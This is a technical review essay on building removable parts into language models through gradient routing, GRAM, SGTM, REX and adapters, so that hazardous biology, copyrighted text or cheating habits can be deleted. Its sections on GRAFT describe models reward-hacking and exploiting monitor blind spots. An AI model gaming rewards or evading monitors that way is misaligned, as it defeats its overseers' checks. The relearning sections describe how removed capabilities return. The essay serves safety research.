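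The backbone trains on every article, so nothing prevents it from learning an article's contents. The separation relies on interference, an idea from *Memorization Sinks*. If a fact appears in only one article, the backbone learns a little of it each time it trains on that article, but updates from millions of other articles erode what it learned in between. The article's sinks are active for far fewer other articles, so they retain more of the fact. Once the sinks predict it, the gradient on the backbone shrinks, as it does with a frozen inoculation adapter. The backbone still learns facts found in many articles, because those articles repeatedly update it in the same direction.

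The earlier work tested this on repeated stories. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between loss on memorized stories and loss on new ones, without making the models worse at new stories. In a smaller test, the method still worked when up to 10% of the labels identifying repeated stories were wrong, but it worked less well when half were wrong.

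To test how well articles could be removed from the Wikipedia model, Ghosal and colleagues turned sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions. They divided the probability of the right answer by the average probability of plausible wrong ones, adjusting for length, and counted the fact as present if the ratio was above 1. They then switched off an article's sinks, switched on those of the most similar article, and repeated the test. For comparison, they retrained a model without the article.

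- Facts that appeared in several articles survived almost unchanged.
- Facts that appeared only in the removed article, and that the retrained model couldn't answer, mostly disappeared.
- Some facts appeared only in the removed article, but the retrained model could work them out from other text. These survived.

So removal had about the same effect as retraining in all three cases. Two post-hoc unlearning methods damaged shared facts at about the same rate as they removed facts found only in the article.

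In a second experiment, the seven Harry Potter books were one source among about 5,000 clusters of web pages. With the books' sinks off, the model predicted their text no better than a model that had never trained on them, and prompts optimized to extract passages worked no better on it than on that other model. Given the opening words of the first book, it continued with text about a city council meeting.

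On four standard benchmarks, the Wikipedia model averaged 56.0% and an ordinary model of the same size averaged 55.5%. The Wikipedia model did no worse, but the benchmarks are weak evidence when scores are this low. On Winogrande, for example, guessing between the two answers would score about 50%, and both models scored only slightly higher.

These tests switched sources off but left their weights in the file, and anyone who has the file and an article's title can regenerate that article's combination of sinks. Ghosal and colleagues say that a developer can remove a source permanently by setting its sinks to zero, but those sinks also serve other articles. Each such deletion removes 1.25% of the pool, so by my calculation about 55 of them would destroy half of it. The scheme as tested therefore suits a company that runs the model on its own servers better than one that publishes the weights.

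Unlike GRAM, NULLs remove only what is specific to each source. If every virology paper were its own source, whatever the papers have in common would end up in the backbone, and switching off all of them would leave the basic virology in place. That would be enough to settle a copyright claim but not to remove a biosecurity risk. A developer could make all of virology a single source, as with Harry Potter, but would have to decide this before training. Roland and colleagues also point out that GRAM keeps some of the restricted data's gradients away from the shared weights, while NULLs let all of them through. No experiment compares the two methods directly.

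### When to train the parts together

A LoRA on a filtered base is enough when the restricted data is fully labeled and a small part of the total, and each user needs only one restricted subject. GRAM was no better under those conditions, and the LoRA has practical advantages. Its base has never trained on the restricted text, whereas GRAM's core learned from about half of the restricted batches in the 800-million-parameter model. The developer can add a subject later by training another LoRA, without planning for it before pretraining. LoRAs also work with existing software, while Roland and colleagues expect building GRAM into a production system to take significant effort.

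Joint training has shown an advantage in two situations. GRAM's modules work better together than separately trained LoRAs do, and GRAM removes much more than either LoRAs or filtering when half of the data has no label. LoRAs would probably also fall behind with a great deal of restricted text, or many passes over it, because they lack capacity, but this hasn't been tested.

GRAM remains a research method. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used it in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

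## What happens when only some of the data is labelled

In most of the experiments so far, every restricted example was correctly labelled, but developers working with pretraining text can't count on that. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant text, but less than half of what it flags is hazardous, and filtering with it removes over 8% of the training data. Raising its threshold would remove less harmless text but miss more hazardous text. The missed documents, like ordinary text, would then train the parameters the developer keeps.

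### One hundred papers and fifty labels

Suppose a training set contains 100 virology papers among a lot of ordinary text, and a classifier has labeled 50 of them. The methods differ in what they do with the other 50.

- Filtering drops the labeled papers and trains the model on the rest, including the 50 that the classifier missed.
- LoRA branches train the base on everything without a virology label, so the base also reads those 50. Deleting the virology LoRA later doesn't change the base.
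- Gradient routing lets the labeled papers update only the forget part. Unlabeled text updates both parts, because most of it is ordinary text that the model needs to learn.

In the toy model with output w + r + f, the base weight w is 1, and learning virology requires adding 2 to the output. If training alternates between labeled and unlabeled papers in small steps, each pair moves f twice as far as r, because both papers update f and only one updates r. Training stops when r + f = 2.

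| Method | Learned by the kept parameters | Output after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 2 | 3 |
| LoRA branch | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient routing | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Gradient routing, labeled updates doubled | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Any of these, with all 100 papers labeled | 0 | 1 |

The results in the first two rows are this bad because the toy model needs only one kind of example to learn the whole lesson, so it learns as much from 50 papers as from 100. Real models learn less from less data, but they can still learn a lot from half the data.

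### Absorption

The toy model splits each unlabeled update evenly because r and f are single numbers. A neuron has an input weight and an output weight, and its effect is their product. If r = ab and f = uv, and e is the remaining error, a small step of size η changes them by about

Δr = η·e·(a² + b²) and Δf = η·e·(u² + v²).

Suppose labeled papers have already raised u and v to 1, while a and b are still 0.1. The next unlabeled paper then changes f 100 times as much as r, an effect called absorption. The same thing happens with ordinary unlabeled text that activates the same neuron, so the forget part can also absorb useful knowledge, which ablation will delete.

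Cloud and colleagues proposed absorption to explain why a developer who has labels would not simply use them to filter the data. Their clearest illustration comes from a model of 303 million parameters trained on educational web pages. Wherever the next token was "California", they let the gradient through only one entry of the model's internal vectors in layers 6 to 18. After training, the output vector for "California" was the one most closely aligned with that entry, followed by other forms of the word, then "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Florida". None of these other tokens had been routed. Adding a single number to that entry was also enough to steer the model toward writing about California. The experiment shows that related words ended up in the same place, but it does not show how much of the model's knowledge of Oregon would disappear if someone deleted that entry.

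### Half the labels missing in GRAM

Roland and colleagues tested partial labelling on models of 400 million parameters, using the same general text and four restricted subjects as their main comparison. They removed the labels from half of the training data. Filtering and the LoRA branches treated the unlabelled half as general text. GRAM ran every unlabelled batch with the core and all four modules active, and updated all of them.

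| Method, with all restricted parts removed | General text | Restricted subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA branches | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |

The scores here are compute ratios averaged over three runs. The filtered model still scored 0.85 on the restricted subjects, although half of the restricted text had been removed from its training data. GRAM trained on all of the restricted text but lost much more of that knowledge after ablation. The LoRA model scored the same as the filtered model because, without its LoRAs, it is a base model trained on the same imperfectly filtered data.

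To make the design work, Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module from 10% of the baseline's MLP to 1.25%, and the core to 95%, which makes the whole layer as wide as the baseline's. As in the main comparison, GRAM also trained on its labeled restricted text more often than the LoRAs did, and the extra training may have helped the modules specialize early.

The test covered only the version with every module ablated. An unlabeled virology batch updates all four modules, so the cybersecurity module could learn some virology. A customer with permission for cybersecurity alone might then get virology too. The results also don't show how good the model is at virology with the virology module on. The test therefore supports using GRAM to produce one safe public model from half-labeled data, but it doesn't yet support selling access to each subject separately.

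### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues varied the amount of missing labels much more widely, in smaller models. Their method, selective gradient masking or SGTM, reserves part of an ordinary Transformer as the forget part instead of adding new neurons. In the main experiments this was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the feed-forward neurons in every block. Training treats text in three ways:

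| Text | Forget part | Retain part |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as unwanted | Active and updated | Active and frozen |
| Labeled as safe | Inactive | Active and updated |
| Unlabeled | Active and updated | Active and updated |

To control the labels exactly, Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and in Spanish translation, and tried to remove its ability in Spanish. A quarter of the English stories were labeled safe and the rest had no label. They then moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabeled group.

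The filtered model learned a good deal of Spanish from even a few missed stories, while the SGTM model's Spanish improved only slowly as more labels went missing. With 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, SGTM removed the language almost as completely as a perfect filter did. The tradeoff was weaker English, about as good as the filtered model's had been after 80% of its training.

They also expressed the Spanish ability left after ablation as an equivalent number of training tokens. They trained ordinary models on all the English plus various amounts of Spanish, and found which amount gave the same loss on Spanish as the ablated SGTM model. With 20% of the Spanish unlabeled, SGTM saw 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens but retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000. The ratio of the second number to the first, about 0.007, is called leakage. Filtering has a leakage of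 1 by definition. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled. Across models from 8 to 64 million parameters, leakage was lower in larger models.

I would treat 0.007 as a best case. Ablation can make a model give extremely low probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss without removing much knowledge. Shilov and colleagues correct for this elsewhere in the paper by training one adjustment per vocabulary item before measuring the loss, but they don't do so for the leakage measurements. Spanish and English also use largely different words, which should make them easier to separate than virology and medicine.

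Classifiers also wrongly flag some English stories as Spanish. Filtering leaves these stories out of training, while SGTM uses them to train only the part of the model that will be deleted. Shilov and colleagues simulated the full range of both kinds of error. Filtering gave better English at most settings, but SGTM removed more Spanish unless the classifier caught every Spanish story. SGTM's advantage in removing Spanish was especially large when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish stories.

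#### Biology in articles about other things

Their Wikipedia experiment used labels with natural errors. An automatic classifier gave each article one topic, so articles labeled as medicine or chemistry could still contain plenty of biology. One filter removed only the articles labeled as biology, and a stricter one also removed those labeled as medicine and health, chemistry, or earth and environment. The table gives each model's result as a fraction of the compute that an unfiltered baseline needs to match it.

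| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Filter out biology and related topics | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| SGTM | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge, even though it trained on the medical articles that the stricter filter threw away. The loss rose across biology text, not just on a few words. The filtered models did better than the baseline on general knowledge because they used the saved training time on additional general articles. Removing military topics instead of biology gave a similar pattern.

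Shilov and colleagues say SGTM offers the best trade-off because its loss on biology is higher than either filter's at any given loss on the other topics. But this compares SGTM with filtered models stopped partway through training, which nobody would choose to deploy. The choice between the finished models is harder. Going from the weaker filter to SGTM cuts biology from 0.05 to 0.01, but it also cuts the related sciences from 0.93 to 0.62. That would be a bad trade-off for a medical company, unless the extra biology that SGTM removes is dangerous.

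The forget part also wasn't much use as a biology module. Before ablation, the model's biology was only as good as the baseline's after 15% of the compute. That figure rose to 70% when the forget part had 256 neurons and biology articles could also update the embeddings and the output matrices of the feed-forward layers, but ablation then left biology at 12% instead of 1%. A developer who only wants to delete the forget part can use the strict version, but one who wants to offer it to trusted users has to accept that more biology knowledge remains after ablation.

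### Why GRAFT removes cheating that nobody flagged

In GRAFT, flagged answers never update the retain adapter, but undetected cheating does, and it earns a high reward. Ward and colleagues give three possible reasons why the retain adapter still learns so little of it. The model may produce less undetected cheating because detected cheating already earns a reward. Each undetected example may cause a smaller update because the forget adapter, like an inoculation adapter, has already made such answers likely. Or the forget adapter may absorb most of each update.

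Roughly, what the retain adapter learns is the number of undetected examples, times the size of each update, times the retain adapter's share. Take 50 examples with updates of size 1, split evenly, for a total of 25 units. Any of these changes alone would cut that to 5:

- The model cheats undetected 10 times instead of 50.
- The probability of the cheating answer's next token rises from 0.05 to 0.81, which makes the gradient on its logit a fifth as large.
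- The retain adapter's share of each update falls from a half to a tenth.

A low rate of cheating after ablation therefore doesn't show which of these happened, but the design of an experiment can rule some of them out.

| Experiment | Less undetected cheating produced | Smaller updates | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on the arithmetic puzzle | Yes, and enough by itself | Possible | Possible |
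| Small environments where undetected cheating continued | No | Possible | Possible |
| Qwen3-32B on recorded transcripts | No, the data was fixed | Possible, but probably not the whole cause | Possible |
| GRAM and SGTM with missing labels | No, the data was fixed | Possible | Possible |

GRAFT outperformed a frozen inoculation adapter on the recorded transcripts. A frozen adapter can shrink updates but can't absorb them, so this result is evidence for absorption, though weak evidence because it comes from single training runs.

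Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly by measuring gradients in the bilingual model. They fed it new stories without masks and divided the size of the gradient in each part of the model by the size of that part's weights. The results fit absorption. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the forget part than in the retain part, and English stories did the reverse. The forget part also got much stronger updates from Spanish than from English.

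The evidence is weaker for the retain part. Its gradients on Spanish were only slightly smaller than on English, which doesn't easily explain why it learned so little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. Two updates of equal size can have very different effects, and one may not improve Spanish at all. They also took these measurements on a model whose forget part had already specialized with every Spanish story labeled, so the result doesn't show that it would specialize as well if half of the labels had been missing from the start.

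The gradient sizes that Ward and colleagues measured in their small environments don't clearly support absorption either. Roland and colleagues attribute their half-labeled result to absorption but say nobody has investigated this directly. So there is good evidence that routing helps when labels are missing, but much less about why it helps.

One experiment could distinguish between absorption and smaller updates as explanations. A developer could keep the forget part active but frozen on unlabeled examples, while still letting labeled examples update it. The forget part would still make the unwanted text more predictable, but it couldn't absorb any updates from unlabeled examples. If ablation removed as much as usual, absorption wouldn't be needed to explain the removal.

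### Random misses and blind spots

Whether the missing labels are random matters a great deal. If a monitor misses a random half of the cheating, the missed cases look just like the caught ones. A forget adapter trained on the caught cases will also make the missed ones likely, and the model cannot learn which cases will be missed. If the monitor has a systematic blind spot, such as never noticing the word "indeed", the model can learn how the missed cases differ from the caught ones. The forget adapter then helps only if what it learned from the caught cases carries over to the missed ones.

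Most of the evidence is about labels that are missing at random. Roland and colleagues removed labels from half of the data without regard to content, and the unlabeled Spanish stories were much like the labeled ones. Ward and colleagues labeled a random fifth of the hacking transcripts. They acknowledge that realistic labeling errors depend on context. The Wikipedia experiment is closer to practice because the biology in an article about medicine differs from the biology in an article about beetles.

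Cloud and colleagues let the model see when labels were available in a toy reinforcement-learning task on a grid. The agent could go to squares marked as diamonds or ghosts, and the researchers wanted it to go only to diamonds. Ablating the module for ghosts steered the agent toward diamonds even when as little as 1% of the data was labeled. But according to Ward and colleagues, the policy had only 273,000 parameters and the grid was only 5 by 5.

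#### Flagging one case in ten

Ward and colleagues combined both kinds of error in their six small environments. Each monitor kept its blind spot, and flagged either all of the cheating it could detect or a random 50%, 25% or 10% of it. They did three training runs for each setting.

GRAFT led to less cheating than a penalty at every level of labelling. In many environments, it cut cheating substantially even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of what it could detect. But GRAFT often did worse than the penalty at the intended task.

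A penalty probably struggles at 10% detection because even the kind of cheating that the monitor can detect earns more than it loses on average. The penalty in this sweep was 2 points, so a cheating answer would lose 0.2 points on average, while using three intensifiers earns 0.3 in the environment with questions about objects. At 50% detection, the average loss would be 1 point, more than the 0.3 gained. GRAFT's target rewards don't depend on the monitor, but its anchor answers did carry a penalty in these environments, so fewer flags presumably weakened that part of its training too.

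#### Swapping what the monitor misses

GRAFT failed most clearly in the addition environment with its blind spot reversed, where the ablated model cheated about 60% of the time. Ward and colleagues explain that in the two environments where the reversal did little harm, the monitor still caught a substantial share of the cheating.

The rates of cheating in the untrained model allow a rough check of this explanation. The middle column is my calculation from those rates.

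| Environment | Share of initial cheating that the monitor can catch | Cheating after GRAFT and ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, standard | 81% | About zero |
| Boss or student, swapped | 67% | About zero |
| Cities, swapped | 41% | About zero |
| Object questions, standard | 20% | About zero |
| Addition, swapped | 19% | About 60% |

The last two rows are a problem for the explanation. Both monitors miss "indeed", the untrained model's most common intensifier in both environments, and both can catch about a fifth of the initial cheating, yet GRAFT worked in one environment and failed in the other. The share a monitor can catch can change during training, so the model may have kept producing flagged words in the object questions but shifted to "indeed" in the addition problems. Ward and colleagues don't report the training curves for the swapped version, which would show whether this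 happened.

A developer can test in advance whether the forget adapter is likely to cover a kind of cheating that the monitor is known to miss. The developer would train the adapter on flagged answers alone, collect some of the missed answers, perhaps through human review, and check whether switching the adapter on makes them more probable. If it doesn't, the retain adapter will get nearly the full update from each of them. The test works only for kinds of cheating that somebody has already found.

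## Whether the separation survives further training

Most results so far come from models that researchers tested right after deleting the removable part. But developers then train the model to follow instructions, customers fine-tune it on their own documents, and someone who wants the missing capability back may train the model on that capability directly. Each kind of training needs its own test, since a method's separation can survive one but not another.

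| Further training | Who would do it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| On the removed subject, after deletion | Someone trying to get the capability back | Tests of GRAM, LoRA branches, SGTM, filtering and post-hoc unlearning |
| On other data, after deletion | A customer adapting the released model | Tests of removable experts |
| On other data, before deletion | The developer, during post-training | Tests of removable experts |
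| Of the base alone, with old adapters put back afterward | The developer, when updating the model | A side result from the same tests |

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM and the LoRA branches only for relearning. They say they don't know whether the post-training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, such as instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, would strengthen or weaken the separation.

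### Why relearning is a matter of cost

Some of the lost performance comes back in any relearning test, because even a model trained on filtered data can still learn whatever it is trained on next. Its poor performance at the start even helps it relearn, since the gradient is largest where the model assigns the correct word the lowest probability. Robustness is therefore the amount of data and computing time needed to restore the lost performance.

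Suppressed knowledge takes much less training to restore than knowledge the model never stored. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 facts and its answer on fact i is g·cᵢ, where cᵢ is 1 if the model has stored the fact and 0 otherwise, and g is a gate that all the facts share. An unlearning method that sets g to 0 makes every answer wrong but leaves every cᵢ at 1. Training on ten of the facts then raises g, which also restores the other 990. In a filtered model, g is 1 and every cᵢ is 0, so training on ten facts teaches only those ten.

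Deeb and Roger designed their unlearning test to distinguish recovering old knowledge from learning something new. They fine-tuned models on some of the facts and tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first set. The relearning tests of GRAM and SGTM instead measure loss on new text about the same subject. This loss falls in both cases, so only a comparison with a model trained on filtered data can tell them apart.

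### Relearning in GRAM and the LoRA branches

Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each SimpleStories model on 128 sequences from every removed topic. The scores are compute ratios. I calculated the last column, which shows how far fine-tuning moved each score toward the baseline's score of 1, as a share of the original distance.

| Method | Removed topics, before | Removed topics, after | Share of the gap closed |
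|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 41% |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 38% |
| Full fine-tuned branches | 0.72 | 0.81 | 30% |
| LoRA branches | 0.69 | 0.77 | 27% |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 89% |

GRAM, filtering and both kinds of branch all gained 0.08 or 0.09. MaxEnt, the post-hoc unlearning method, gained 0.14 and ended with almost the same score as a model that had never unlearned anything. The branches seem slightly more resistant to further training than filtering, but this is partly because they are worse at stories in general. DEMix gained the least, from 0.26 to 0.30, because it had learned so little before.

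GRAM makes a capability harder to relearn by keeping the core from learning it; deleting the module isn't enough by itself. When Roland and colleagues raised the probability that the core learns from restricted stories from 0 to 1, the score after relearning rose from 0.78 to 0.97. At a probability of 1, the model recovers about as fully as one treated with MaxEnt, even though the developer still deletes the whole module.

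The methods ranked in the same order in the 800-million-parameter models, which were tested on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. After fine-tuning on 512 sequences per subject, or about 0.5 million tokens, GRAM and the LoRA branches resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, and much better than MaxEnt.

Resistance also grew with model size. In the smallest models, training on the sample restored much of the performance on the removed subjects. In larger ones, the score after relearning moved closer to the score before it, for GRAM, LoRA and filtering alike. Roland and colleagues point out that much of this follows from the test's design, because the sample stayed the same size while the training data grew. By my calculation, half a million tokens is about 22% of the text on one restricted subject at 50 million parameters, but only 0.2% at 5 billion. So the trend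 doesn't show that a large model would resist a sample scaled up with the model. Roland and colleagues describe the test as a model of a limited adversary, and they expect partial recovery, even from filtered models, when the adversary has much more data or computing power.

### The cost of recovering biology

Shilov and colleagues measured how much training it took to restore biology to the Wikipedia models from which they had removed it. They fine-tuned every weight on equal parts biology and other text until the loss on biology matched that of a model trained on everything. The last column is calculated from the amount of biology in the original data, which was 3.7% of 3.7 billion tokens, or about 137 million.

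| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens | As a share of the original biology text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million | 9% |
| Filtered, biology only | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Filtered, biology and related topics | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

Restoring a filtered model took nearly two-thirds as much biology text as the filter had withheld. The unlearned model needed about a seventh of that amount. How hard it is to restore a capability in practice also depends on whether the training data is public. Anyone can download biology articles, so the only obstacle is computing time, but an attacker would have to steal a company's private code first.

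SGTM's lead over the weaker filter is small, and it may reflect a worse model rather than better removal. SGTM had a higher loss on general text, and a model that is worse overall takes longer to relearn biology. To check this, Shilov and colleagues started from filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same general loss as SGTM. Late in fine-tuning, SGTM's recovery curve met that of the model filtered for biology alone. SGTM had removed more biology than either filter right after ablation, so some of that advantage disappears with retraining.

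### The dispute over the virology test

Cloud and colleagues reported a relearning test in 2024 that drew an objection about this kind of comparison. In a 700-million-parameter model, they routed the gradients on 20 tokens connected with virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to one region of the network and then deleted that region. The deletion greatly raised the loss on all text, so they fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on general educational web pages to repair the damage. They then trained the model for 20 steps on two virology examples and recorded the lowest loss it reached on other virology text.

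The loss ended 0.182 higher than before the deletion on virology and 0.032 higher on general web pages, which correspond to perplexity increases of about 20% and 3%. The loss also rose on virology words that the researchers hadn't routed, so the deletion had done more than suppress the 20 routed tokens.

A reader objected that the model had less chance to recover its performance on virology than on web text. During the repair, it saw 32 different web pages but only two virology examples, repeatedly. With so little virology data, the model might stay worse at virology even if the deletion had damaged its performance on both equally.

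The researchers accepted this and changed the test. They retrained the model on its original training mixture, which contains some of the virology text, and repeated this 12 times with different data. The loss on web pages returned almost to its old value, while the loss on virology stayed about 0.1 above its own. They argued that if the deletion had done nothing specific to virology, both losses should have recovered at about the same rate.

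The fairer test left a little over half of the original effect. I don't think it fully answers the objection, because a general training mixture presumably contains far more ordinary text than virology, so the model still gets more practice on ordinary text. Both versions of the test also lack a filtered model retrained the same way for comparison, so we can't tell whether 0.1 is large.

In defending the first version, the researchers mentioned that repairing the model by training on web pages had lowered its loss on virology as well as on general text. This is expected if the rest of the network had come to rely on the deleted region. Removing that region disrupts the processing of all text, including text about viruses, and training on any text repairs some of the damage. Loss measured right after deletion therefore overstates how much of the subject is gone. A model's performance on a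 removed subject can also improve without any training on that subject, which is a concern for anyone who fine-tunes a model for ordinary purposes.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tested how removal holds up under such ordinary fine-tuning. They also took finished models that had already learned the hazardous material and tried to move it into new parts. This is harder than keeping a subject separate from the start of pretraining, as GRAM and SGTM do. Cloud's team had tried and failed to make their expand-route-ablate procedure work by fine-tuning.

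The method, called REX, works on mixture-of-experts models. Two of the three models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Intern-S2, have 256 small experts per layer, of which the router picks eight for each token. Gemma-4-26B-A4B has 128 and also uses eight. REX proceeds in five steps:

1. Count how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In every layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference between the two. These copies are the target experts. Scale the originals down, to between 0.3 and 0.7 of their strength.
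2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the target experts, and general text updates only the original ones, with the target experts inactive. The router learns from both, while attention and the other shared weights stay frozen.
3. Delete the target experts and apply the unlearning method RMU to what remains.
4. Put the target experts back and post-train the whole model.
5. Delete them again before releasing the model to the public. Authorized users get the version that still has them.

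Masking the gradients in step 2 controls where new knowledge is stored, but this isn't enough because the original experts already hold older knowledge. Jin and colleagues therefore add penalties that train the router to send hazardous text to the target experts and keep general text away from them. On biosecurity text, the target experts' share of the routing weight rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. After deletion, Intern-S2 scored 68.4% on hazardous biology with gradient masking alone and 64.3% with the full procedure.

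That score comes from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Random guessing scores 25%. The fine-tuning in the last three rows of the table used 250 million tokens of general instruction data, from which Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material.

| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
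| Target experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| RMU alone | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Target experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Target experts deleted, then RMU, then fine-tuned | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| The same, but with the target experts attached during fine-tuning | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

Deleting the experts removes something specific to them. When Jin and colleagues instead deleted eight random original experts per layer from Intern-S2, the biology score averaged 78.9%, close to the complete model's 79.4% at that stage. But most of the knowledge, measured as the score above the guessing level, remains after the deletion: 65% in Qwen3.5, 67% in Intern-S2 and 84% in Gemma 4. The low scores before fine-tuning depend heavily on RMU, the kind of unlearning that relearning tests have shown to be fragile.

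After fine-tuning without any life-science data, the models treated with RMU alone returned nearly to their original scores. More surprisingly, when Jin and colleagues also deleted the target experts before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 returned to 63.0% and Intern-S2 to 64.6%, almost exactly their scores after deletion alone. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have undone the unlearning but left the effect of the deletion in place. Gemma 4 kept more of the unlearning and ended 14.5 points below its score after deletion alone.

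Leaving the target experts attached during fine-tuning and deleting them afterward lowered the final scores by another 9.6 to 20.2 points. Jin and colleagues explain that the router sends related text to the target experts, so the updates from that text go to those experts and are deleted with them. Another possible reason is that, with the experts attached, the model already predicts biology-related text fairly well, which leaves less for the other weights to learn, as with a frozen inoculation adapter. Freezing the target experts during fine-tuning would help distinguish the two explanations. If the final scores were just as low, updates to those experts would not explain the drop.

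Jin and colleagues also compared REX with nine unlearning methods under the same fine-tuning, and REX ended with the lowest score in all six combinations of model and subject. Their separately tuned version of RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3% on biology in Qwen3.5. Gradient difference started lower than REX in Gemma 4, at 28.6%, but finished at 77.4%. The margins were smaller on cybersecurity, ranging from 13.3 points in Qwen3.5 to 1.5 points in Gemma 4, and a 1.5-point difference means little with a single training run per method.

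REX also makes the model worse at related subjects. Qwen3.5's score on the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU fell from 86.9% to 66.9% before fine-tuning and recovered to 72.8% after it, while its average on all the other subjects dropped by only 2 points. RMU alone avoided most of this loss. Jin and colleagues take the loss as a sign that REX removes knowledge, whereas RMU only blocks answers to the test. That is plausible, but a hospital using the public model would still have a model that is worse at biology and health.

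#### Fine-tuning before and after release

REX gets its best results by fine-tuning with the target experts in place, which only the developer can do because the public model is released without them. Jin and colleagues motivate the work by noting that people routinely fine-tune open models after release, but their best results don't cover that case. In the closest test, the experts were absent during fine-tuning, and two of the three models ended at about 63 to 65%.

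The released model might do better than that row suggests, because it has already been fine-tuned once and a second round on similar data may change it less. Fine-tuning the released model on the same 250 million tokens would show whether it does. Jin and colleagues also didn't fine-tune any model on the hazardous text, so REX has no relearning result to compare with those of GRAM and SGTM. A model that returns to 63% after fine-tuning on general instructions alone would probably do worse on such a test than a filtered one.

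Developers who plan to delete a part of the model should do so at the end of post-training. Both schedules use the same fine-tuning data, and the later deletion removed more in every case.

### Changing the base under an old adapter

Suppose a developer has a frozen base with a virology LoRA and then improves the base, without the LoRA attached. The layer's weights change from W to W′, and because earlier layers have changed too, its input changes from x to x′. With the old LoRA put back, the layer computes

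h = W′x′ + BAx′.

Deleting the LoRA leaves W′x′, which is exactly the updated base's output. So updating the base doesn't spoil the removal, provided the new training data contains no virology. But it can degrade the capability for customers who are supposed to have it, because B and A were fitted to the old inputs and the old base's mistakes. In the toy model, an adapter with f = 2 corrects a base of w = 1 to the target of 3. If an update moves w to 1.5, the same adapter overshoots to 3.5.

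REX gives some idea of how large this mismatch can be, because RMU changes the rest of the model while the target experts are detached. When Jin and colleagues put the experts back, the complete model's biology score fell only from 81.8% to 80.8% in Qwen3.5, but from 79.4% to 61.9% in Intern-S2. An ordinary update of the same size might do less harm, because RMU deliberately disrupts how a model handles hazardous text.

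After post-training with everything attached, Intern-S2's score returned to 78.6%. The experts fitting in again can't explain the whole recovery, because the score without them also rose, from 29.6% to 55.0%. The experts' contribution, measured as the difference between the scores with and without them, shrank from 32.3 to 23.6 points.

A mismatch between an inoculation adapter and the base model would affect removal too, because the adapter protects the other weights only while it produces the unwanted trait. Zhou and colleagues designed the min-min objective for their security vector to withstand this kind of change in the base model. A developer reusing an inoculation adapter on a new version of the base should first check that it still produces the trait there.

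### Habits after further training

The measurements of habits after removing GRAFT's forget adapter or an inoculation adapter don't show how another round of training would affect those habits. The results for virology and biology are a poor guide to this, because a model that has lost the habit of cheating can still cheat, so it may relearn the habit with only a little training.

Further reinforcement learning could easily bring the removed behavior back. If a developer ablates the forget adapter and then trains the model on tasks with the same loophole, cheating earns the same reward as before, and nothing routes the updates to a separate adapter. The model would probably learn to cheat again, as the untreated model did. A model trained on filtered data would too, so relearning wouldn't count against the removal method. But the developer would have to keep the monitor and the routing in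 place for every later stage of training in which the model can cheat.

Harmless fine-tuning would be a more revealing test, especially for Qwen3-32B, which after GRAFT cheated less on request than the model trained only on honest transcripts. Both models could be fine-tuned on the same unrelated data. If the GRAFT model's cheating rate then rose from zero toward the other model's, its extra resistance was probably suppression, which fine-tuning tends to remove. A rise well past the other model's rate would be worse, because it would suggest that the retain adapter had learned to hack after all.
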